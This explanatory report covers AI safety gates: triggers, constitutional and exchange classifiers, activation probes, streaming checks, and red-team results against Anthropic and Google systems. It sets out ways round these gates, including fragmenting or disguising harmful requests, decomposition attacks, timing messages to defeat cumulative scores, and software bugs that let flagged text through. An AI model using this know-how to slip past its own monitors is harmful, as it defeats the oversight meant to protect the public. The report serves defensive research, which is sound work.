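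The rule works only if the agent's estimate of its own error rate is about right. Even getting an estimate is hard for a language model writing free text. The model assigns a probability to each word, but a correct answer can have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it. Developers can instead have the model answer several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. This catches guesses, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

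*Out-of-distribution detection* measures how different an input is from the training data. One common approach compares the numbers a network computes for the new input with those it computed for its training examples, and triggers if they are too far apart. A developer might set the limit so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and the other 5% cause false alarms.

A system could instead stop when a model estimates that an input is improbable, but this can fail badly. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained image models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that the models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to pictures of animals and vehicles.

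Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would be only a rough guide to harm. A language model's training data contains plenty of fraud, malware and dangerous chemistry, so a harmful request can be familiar and the model can be confident in its answer. Harmless requests can also be unfamiliar, because people use open-ended systems largely for things that nobody has written before. A vaccine researcher asking about a virus discovered last month is further from the training data than someone asking for a standard phishing email. Forged invoices are especially hard for this kind of trigger to catch, because a good forgery copies a known supplier's layout and wording exactly and may look more familiar than a genuine invoice from a new supplier.

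Unfamiliarity seems more useful as a check on the gate's classifier. If a classifier trained on English examples receives a request in Hungarian, a low harm score is little evidence that the request is safe. The gate can treat that score as missing and send the request to a slower check or a person. This catches some requests disguised to get past the classifier, such as those written in cipher, but it also delays people asking ordinary questions in Hungarian.

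### Risk that builds up over a conversation

An accumulation trigger acts on a whole conversation, or on several, because a series of acceptable messages can add up to something that the policy forbids. A simple version comes from quality control in factories. The gate gives each message a suspicion score, subtracts a small allowance, and keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

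Here $s_t$ is the score of message *t* and $k$ is the allowance. Suppose $k$ is 0.1 and the gate acts when the total reaches 0.8. Ordinary messages scoring 0.05 leave the total at zero however long the conversation lasts. Messages scoring 0.2 would each pass a check that scores messages one at a time, but eight in a row set off the gate. A patient attacker can get around this by sending two ordinary messages after each suspicious one, which cancels the increase.

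Long conversations can also weaken the model's safety training. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Checking every message in the same way would not solve this, because a late question may be dangerous only in light of what the user wrote hours earlier.

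About a week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI later put reliability at over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

OpenAI made a larger change in May 2026, which it describes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that emerge gradually. It also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry relevant context from one conversation to later ones. A separate model writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only for serious safety concerns. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to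 others. OpenAI says it may extend the method to biology or cybersecurity.

In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the risk was spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, but a rate that rose by 50% must have started at two-thirds or lower, so the older safeguards failed at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests, despite the earlier figure of 95%. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so failures in everyday use were probably much rarer.

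The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT unduly cautious in a later, harmless conversation. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries.

Some harmful projects look routine even in aggregate. Anthropic's misuse report describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. The manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic says each request seemed mundane. A gate could have detected the problem only by connecting the requests to the intended customers.

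Accumulation also requires the gate to identify which messages belong together. In another of Anthropic's cases, a single account resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Adding up suspicion across that account would mix one customer's virology with everyone else's work. The Yemeni group created the opposite problem by splitting its project across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole.

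### Who is asking

An authorisation trigger depends on who the user is. Anyone can claim in a request to be a vaccine researcher. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed using facts that are harder to fake, such as a confirmed position at a research institution. A developer would define categories of specialist knowledge and publish the credentials each requires. A classifier would assign each output to a category, and the system would release specialist material only to users with the right credentials. It would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

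This is partly meant to counter *decomposition attacks*, in which someone breaks a harmful question into technical questions that each look legitimate. A gate that judges only content must either allow those questions for everyone or block them for everyone.

Wybitul also suggested building the classifier into the model. During training, only examples of advanced virology would adjust a small part of the network, called an expert module, so that the specialist knowledge ended up there. The network would also learn a switch that turns the module on when an answer needs it.

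Suppose someone asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The model starts to answer, and the switch turns on the virology module. Software outside the model detects this and checks whether the user has virology credentials. If not, the software halts the answer.

Rewording the question should not avoid the check, because the model would still need the module to answer well. But if the rest of the network had learned enough virology to answer without it, the switch would stay off. Wybitul offers the design as a hypothesis. Researchers have used this training method, *gradient routing*, to create specialised modules in smaller models, but it still needs testing in large ones. Developers would also have to choose the categories before the initial training, which makes it hard to add a new danger later.

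The access programmes that companies ran in 2026 are simpler. They verify a person or organisation, then relax the restrictions or provide a stronger model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Customers may use the access only for the work approved in their application. They must name someone to watch for misuse by insiders and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

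Verifying a user need not unlock every blocked activity. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, which covers the Opus and Sonnet models, separates dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, from activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. Security professionals cannot unlock the second category through the self-service application.

The main weakness is that knowing who someone is does not reveal their purpose. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application suggested that civilian researchers were behind the project, but the work would be done at a military research institute. Anthropic says that the people in its biology cases are working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It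 also points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought their work was basic or defensive science. Those who did could have honestly answered every question about their identity and intentions.

Anthropic nevertheless concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier capabilities in biology. It argues that classifiers cannot reliably infer intent in highly technical dual-use work, and so cannot both enable the benefits and prevent the harm. This is a strong argument against relying on content alone, but a weaker one for relying on credentials, because some of the scientists in these cases would have had genuine ones. Much of the protection in such programmes probably comes from conditions such as approved uses and continued monitoring.

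Credentials can also be stolen. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports one response to this kind of risk. Individual members of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme must pass a government ID check to join. Since September 2026, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential stored in a physical device, to keep their trusted access.

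### Caps on effects

A gate can limit the scale of an agent's actions without interpreting any text. It might cap the office agent at $5,000 of payments a day and 50 email recipients an hour. The gate triggers when the next action would take a total over its cap. This works equally well whether the agent has misread an invoice, followed an instruction planted in an email, or failed in a way nobody anticipated.

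A cap limits the size of a loss but does not prevent it. If the agent can pay out $5,000 a day and somebody reviews the account every three days, fraud can cost at most about $15,000 before the review. The owner can therefore base the cap on how much they can afford to lose, which is usually easier than estimating how often a classifier will fail.

The bound holds only if every payment counts towards the same total. Ten copies of the agent with separate totals could together spend $50,000. Even with a shared total, two copies might check it at the same moment and both find room for a payment when only one payment fits. To prevent this, the gate should reserve the money before it approves a payment, and release the reservation if the payment fails.

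Anything under the cap gets through, including a forged invoice for $4,800. Some harms also have little to do with quantity. Emailing the payroll file to one outsider uses only one of the 50 allowed recipients and doesn't count toward the spending cap at all. The recipient cap can also block urgent messages. If a food company discovers that a product is contaminated and asks its agent to warn 4,000 customers, the cap would stop the warning after 50, even though delay is the main danger. Raising the cap would raise it for every kind of email, so it is probably better to let a named person lift it for one task.

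Caps are much less useful for text. A limit on the number of questions slows down someone probing a gate for weaknesses, but one answer may contain all the dangerous information a user needs.

### A person who can stop the system

The last kind of trigger is a person's decision to stop the system. The person may be a user watching an agent work or someone at the company reviewing what a classifier has flagged. People can act on considerations that nobody wrote into a policy. If the office agent is about to send a cheerful payment reminder to a business customer whose owner died yesterday, the user can stop it even if no policy covers that case.

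Reviewers can also investigate beyond the original trigger. After Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests about chikungunya, the company's investigators looked into their source and found a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers from regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days. At OpenAI, a small team reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others. OpenAI says the team can ban accounts, and that the company may contact the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

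A user can stop an agent's mistake only if they notice it in time. If the agent takes an action every two seconds and the user needs 30 seconds to recognise a problem, about 15 more actions will take effect before the user tries to stop it. Mistakes are also harder to catch when they aren't visible. A message reading "14 invoices paid" gives the user no reason to object, even if one of the payments went to a fraudster.

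The stop control also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Typing "stop" into the chat only adds text for the model to interpret, and the model may not process it until the current step finishes. A button that triggers separate software to cut off the agent's tool access does not depend on how the model responds.

### Joining triggers together

Designers usually combine triggers. The simplest way is to join them with "or", so the system stops if any one of them fires. A harmful request then gets through only if every trigger misses it, but a harmless request is blocked if any trigger fires wrongly. Adding a trigger this way therefore cannot increase misses or reduce false blocks.

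Take three triggers that each miss 20% of harmful requests and block 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, joining them with "or" gives

- a miss rate of $0.2^3$, or 0.8%
- a false-block rate of $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%.

Joining them with "and", so that the system stops only when all three act, reduces false blocks to one in a million but raises misses to $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%.

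Assuming that the triggers miss independently is optimistic. If all three use the same text, one good disguise may get past them all, and the combined miss rate could remain at 20%. Attackers will look for such a disguise, so it helps to combine triggers that measure different things. For example, rewording a forged invoice may get it past both a subject classifier and an unfamiliarity detector, but it would not affect a trigger based on the payment amount.

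Practical designs join conditions with both "or" and "and". Wybitul's proposal blocks specialist material only if the output falls into a restricted category *and* the user lacks the credentials for it. Compared with blocking the whole category, this gives verified researchers access, including any who intend harm. A designer could then add "or the payment exceeds the cap" and "or a person has pressed stop", because neither condition should depend on the user's credentials.

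A system should not treat a trigger's failure to fire as evidence that a request is safe. In one version of their system, Khan and colleagues gave the model extra encouragement to help whenever the keyword rules flagged nothing. On disguised attacks, agents then behaved more harmfully than they did with no safety system, because the model was encouraged to help with any attack that evaded the rules.

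The best number of triggers to join depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests a day and ten harmful ones. With the error rates above, one trigger misses two harmful requests a day and blocks 10,000 harmless ones. Three independent triggers joined with "or" miss about one harmful request every 12 days but block almost 30,000 harmless ones a day. A fourth would block nearly 10,000 more harmless requests a day and catch about one more harmful request every 16 days. Adding it could be worthwhile for requests that would help somebody build a biological weapon, but hardly for those that would produce only minor harm, such as a rude poem.

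## Classifiers as gates, before and during an answer

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers described a classifier gate that refused about 0.05% of real traffic, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. The gate's developers described kinds of content in ordinary language rather than listing harmful outputs, and a language model turned the descriptions into training examples.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

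The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a *constitution*, a set of rules describing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, forbidden content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals and scale up their production, while permitted content includes lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the permitted categories, the classifier could learn to treat all chemistry as forbidden.

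The rest of the process is mostly automatic:

1. A language model that has no training to refuse writes requests covering every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any examples in which the first one refused anyway.
3. Software makes variants of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or wrapping it in a known jailbreak technique, sometimes several of these at once. The label, harmful or harmless, stays the same.
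4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new attacks, including long ones and ones that unfold over several messages.
5. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text and train a language model to predict the labels.

The third step accounts for much of the classifier's ability to generalise. Suppose the training data contains one forbidden request in 20 languages and a dozen disguises. Because every version has the same label, the classifier can best predict that label from what the versions have in common, which is their content. It also starts as a language model that already relates a Hungarian sentence to its English translation. A request in a language or disguise missing from the training data therefore has a fair chance of getting the right score, whereas a keyword list would have none. The classifier is least reliable on requests the constitution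 doesn't cover, or where all the harmful examples happen to share some irrelevant feature.

To cover a new danger, the developers edit the constitution and generate new data. The hard part is deciding what the rules should be. Anthropic uses four categories for the cybersecurity gate on Claude Fable 5. The gate is meant to block "prohibited use", which includes writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scanning public systems, but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. It should allow benign work such as debugging.

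One of these rules depends on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but allow it to find the rest. A classifier has to estimate from the text how hard a flaw is to find, and the correct label for a request can change when a competitor releases a better model.

### The first version and its two sets of results

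Sharma and colleagues used one classifier for requests and another for answers. They tested a prototype by *red-teaming*, in which people try to break a system's safeguards on its developer's behalf. They invited 405 people to seek answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. The goal was to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on the vast majority of questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of trying, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

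That prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. The developers then built a more practical version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues measured the 3,000 hours and the 0.38-point increase on different systems, though people often quote them together. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, eventually discovered one universal jailbreak.

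### Reading the request and the answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the two-classifier design and found two general weaknesses. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text so that the request classifier did not detect it. An attacker could also have the model answer in substitute terms, so that the answer classifier, which did not see the request, missed the harmful meaning.

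These disguises also make the model less capable, so an attacker who gets past the gate this way receives worse help. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. But the large gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the model's performance even less.

The remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which scores the request alone and then, as the model writes, keeps scoring the answer together with the request. Scattered pieces usually have to come back together in the answer, where they are easier to spot. Substitute terms are easier to interpret alongside the request that introduced them.

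To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, which they defined as attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. The rate roughly halved, although two is a small number to base a rate on. The best evidence for the exchange classifier may be how long the most successful attacks took. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

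The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### A probe for all traffic, and a stronger classifier for the rest

Most traffic is plainly harmless, so a gate can save compute by checking everything with a light classifier and passing only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Developers can set the light classifier to flag very readily, because a user whose harmless exchange is flagged still gets an answer if the stronger classifier clears it.

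In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the light classifier used about a third as much compute as the strong one and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore used 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the strong classifier on everything. The light classifier accounted for 77% of that, so further reductions had to come from the light classifier.

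They replaced it with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations. The main model computes these numbers anyway in order to write, so the probe only has to multiply each one by a learned weight and add up the results. For token *t*, the score is

$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and $w$ and $b$ come from training. The score is a *logit*: zero means even odds that the exchange is harmful, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In their example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

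The score for a single token can jump for no good reason, so the deployed probe uses a running average. During training, the researchers averaged over 16 tokens and found that much shorter or longer windows worked less well. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of successful attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged more harmless science requests, which is tolerable in a first stage but would be a serious problem if it blocked directly.

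When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system runs the stronger classifier and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives a question about vaccine production a score of 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance of harm, and the classifier gives it −4, or about 2%. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.7, or 33%. If the classifier's score were 1 instead, the combined score would be 1.55, or 82%. With a threshold of zero, chosen for illustration, the exchange would pass only in the first case.

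Averaging helps because the two components tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on similar data. In the experiments behind this design, the researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, so the measured benefit is probably a little too high.

This table compares the four designs, with compute as a percentage of the old design's:

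| Design | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Light classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

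The final design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Some of that saving comes from newer classifiers and better engineering; the updated strong classifier alone cut compute threefold. The researchers measured the refusal rate in December 2025 by running the gate in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

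Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first version. Their rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%, though, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe clearly saved compute, but it doesn't seem to have reduced refusals.

Probes also have practical limits. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a cybersecurity probe that enforces one fixed policy on one model. Changing the policy means training a new probe, and running a probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that uses somebody else's model over the internet usually lacks that access, so it has to rely on the provider's probe or use a classifier that reads text.

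### What a failed search for a universal jailbreak shows

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks are found at a steady rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 580 hours. Twenty people working full-time would reach that total in less than a week. The result is therefore good evidence that the gate stops casual attackers and small groups with little time, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

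Hours of testing also vary greatly in value, so a bounty programme alone can miss serious attacks. For the cascade that used a light classifier instead of a probe, the programme produced no attack that got the model to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Yet Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

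While working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Computer Weekly reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. That is progress, but several hours is still a short time. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

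The comparison between the designs is also less certain than it looks in the table. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards in the meantime. The final design is probably more robust, but these counts alone don't show by how much.

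Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because, they argue, a beginner who wants to build a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers at many separate steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. An attack that works on one question in three would be of limited use to a beginner. This seems right, but a trained chemist who is stuck on a single step needs only one answer, and a count of universal jailbreaks is weak evidence of how hard that answer is to get.

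### Stopping in the middle of an answer

An exchange classifier can halt an answer as soon as its score crosses the threshold, but by then it has processed only part of the text. *FreoStream* (2026), a research design for such gates, identifies their basic handicap as having to score each token without the tokens that follow it. Waiting for more text gives the gate more context but lets the user read more of the answer before it can be stopped.

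Checking continuously also creates more chances for error. The tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026) count an answer as unsafe if the gate triggers at any point, which matches real use, where one false alarm ends the answer. If a classifier wrongly crossed its threshold on one token in a million, independently each time, a 2,000-token answer would have a 0.2% chance of being wrongly blocked, four times the total share of traffic that Anthropic's final design refused. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens usually get similar scores, so errors cluster, but long answers are still more likely to be wrongly blocked than short ones.

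Training such a classifier is awkward because the labels usually apply to whole answers. Take two answers that begin with the same harmless paragraph about viruses, after which one turns into a dangerous protocol. If every token inherits the label of its answer, the shared paragraph is "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other, and the classifier learns to score it at 50%. The first version of Constitutional Classifiers trained on labels of this kind. For the probe, Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's contribution to the training error by

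$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. With $\tau = 1$, a token scoring 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one scoring −3. The probe can therefore score the harmless paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, even in the answer that later turns dangerous. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight and a large penalty, which is appropriate given that it would have ended the answer.

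*Kelp* (2025) addresses a related fault. A gate trained only on its verdict at the last token learns to be accurate at the end, so it tends to stop too late. *Kelp* adds a penalty whenever the estimated probability of harm falls from one token to the next. The reasoning is that once an answer contains something dangerous, later text cannot make it safe. This holds well for a weapons protocol but less well when the next sentence removes an ambiguity, for example by showing that an alarming passage describes a mistake that a laboratory should avoid.

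A gate can also try to predict how the answer will continue. StreamGuard, one of several systems surveyed in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), estimates how harmful the likely continuations are. Such a gate can stop an answer before the model writes the dangerous part, but it will sometimes block an answer that would have stayed general or ended in a refusal.

Alibaba's Qwen models have a companion gate that leaves more of the decision to the operator. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one part that labels the request and another that labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The surrounding software then determines whether a request's label justifies interrupting the conversation.

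*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) explains a shortcut that all these gates can learn. In most collections of training answers, nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can score well by judging only the request. It would look accurate in a test built from similar data but miss a dangerous reply to an innocent question, and catching such replies is the main reason to check answers. Exchange classifiers may be prone to this too, since they read the request. Cunningham and colleagues used their request classifier as the exchange classifier with no special training. Red-teamers still found it harder to beat than the old pair, so it must have used some information from the answers, but a test with matched safe and unsafe replies to the same question would give more direct evidence.

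### What the user has already read

Stopping an answer partway does not remove the text already on the user's screen. One remedy is *buffering*, which means holding text back until the gate has checked it, as OpenAI does for users it suspects of breaking its policies. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the answer is 1,000 tokens long. Holding back the whole answer makes the user wait 20 seconds before seeing any text. Holding back only the latest 50 tokens delays the text by one second. But if the classifier's score crosses the threshold only after 200 tokens of a dangerous protocol, the user will already have 150 of them.

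SentGuard, another system in that survey, holds back about a sentence at a time and releases each piece once a classifier has passed it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* itself describes a gate that is guaranteed never to release the piece of text that would complete a forbidden pattern, and to reach the same result as a gate that holds back the entire answer. The guarantee covers only a narrow policy that the operator has spelled out in advance. According to the paper, the gate cannot handle paraphrase and context the way a learned classifier can. Buffering keeps the user from reading text the gate has rejected, but the user still sees any text the gate wrongly accepts.

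Even when a classifier correctly flags an answer, a bug in the surrounding software can let the answer continue. During the first red-teaming programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the classifier had flagged the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the complete system as well as the classifier.

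### How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's gates differ

Cunningham and colleagues describe how OpenAI also screens in two stages on two of its 2025 systems, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute checks whether the content is dangerous. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, screens for harmful exchanges and jailbreak attempts from the start.

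A topic is much easier to recognise than an intention, so OpenAI's first stage can be simple and still reliable on ordinary text. In a service with few biology questions, it would also send little to the second stage. Its likely weak point is a biology request disguised as another topic, which it would never pass to the stronger classifier. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI has since added classifiers that use the model's activations, which may make such disguises less effective.

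*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products. The probes in the paper read only the user's input, so they can trigger a refusal before an answer begins but cannot stop an answer partway through. The researchers leave training probes on the model's answers to future work.

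Their main difficulty was prompt length. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts raised costs more than tenfold. One reason for the poor performance is that surrounding text can dilute the signal from a harmful passage. Suppose a simple probe averages its score over all tokens, and the harmful passage has 100 tokens that score 5 while all other tokens score −1. The average is 2 in a 200-token prompt, but −0.94 in a 10,000-token prompt.

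Kramár and colleagues therefore replaced the average with designs that respond to the highest-scoring part of the prompt. One adds together the highest score from each of several scoring components. Another takes the largest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. These designs improved results on long prompts, but the researchers found that a probe also needs varied training data to cope with other changes in the input, such as conversations of several turns.

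For its second stage, Google used a general language model with written instructions, where Anthropic trained a specialised classifier. The rule for combining them is different as well:

- If the probe's score is below a lower threshold, the request passes.
- If it is above an upper threshold, the gate acts on the probe's verdict alone.
- Between the two, the language model decides.

One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, the probe can't block anything until the classifier has also checked it. This protects users from the probe's high-confidence mistakes. That protection may matter more for Anthropic because its probe flagged more harmless science.

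Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to what the gate blocks. There is no good basis for ranking their gate against Anthropic's, even though this result sounds much worse, because the two teams measured different things and neither company has published a test of both gates on the same attacks. Anthropic counted attacks that worked across most of eight weapons questions, while Google studied individual cybersecurity prompts, which closely resemble legitimate security work.

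### Tests of the gates on Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it also released Mythos 5, the same model without some of the gates, to a small group of vetted users. Attackers therefore had a strong reason to try to get past Fable 5's gates.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a cybersecurity gate that closely follows the 2026 research design. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier, and blocking depends on both verdicts together. The developers repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers to the training data. They also gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, reasoning that these make large-scale abuse possible.

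At launch, Fable's gates triggered in just under 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable to the 0.05% in the research paper, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's gates cover entire subjects, while the earlier gate covered only weapons.

One test used ExploitBench, which asks a model to attack 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The gates flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody in this test was trying to hide anything, so it measures how well the gates recognise open misuse. Even then, an agent can work for many turns before its conduct looks clearly forbidden. The early turns were probably preparation, since Anthropic reports that Fable made no progress on its cyberattack evaluations when the gates blocked answers outright.

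Attempts to get past the gates gave more varied results:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Got answers to single questions, then some multi-step agent work |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar gates | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
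| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar gates | At least ten days | One attack on Firefox and several simpler tasks, but nothing universal |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar gates | About 20 hours | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |

The launch announcement says that a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, participants spent most of this effort attacking Opus 4.8 with a similar set of gates. Opus had the same classifier but needed a different probe, because a probe depends on its model's activations. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through an API or rewind the conversation after a block, both of which real attackers can do in many settings.

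AISI's result deserves the most weight, because its experts attacked the final gates on Fable with methods they chose themselves. Within hours, they had a jailbreak that worked for single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got an agent to complete several harmful steps, but not reliably a whole task. Anthropic had expected the gates to withstand top experts for several days. AISI called its findings interim and was still working on the attack at launch.

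Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single questions and found that Fable complied with none of the harmful requests. But AISI succeeded on the same kind of question, which suggests that a gate's performance against published techniques poorly predicts its performance against new ones.

The clearest comparison between models comes from the automated attacker, which could rewind after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both behind their normal gates, and 5% with Fable. The new gates are therefore much harder to get past than the older ones. The percentages do not apply to serious attacks, though, because many of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server.

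Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect an attacker before any large-scale use. By that standard, a gate that holds for three days can be adequate if someone notices the attempt on the second day.

Disputes about what counts as a jailbreak began within days of the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker's claim to have broken the model with prompts alone, which Anthropic rejected. Amazon researchers reported that they had prompted Fable into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Mythos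 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly blocks more routine programming requests. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new gates and judged both extraordinarily strong.

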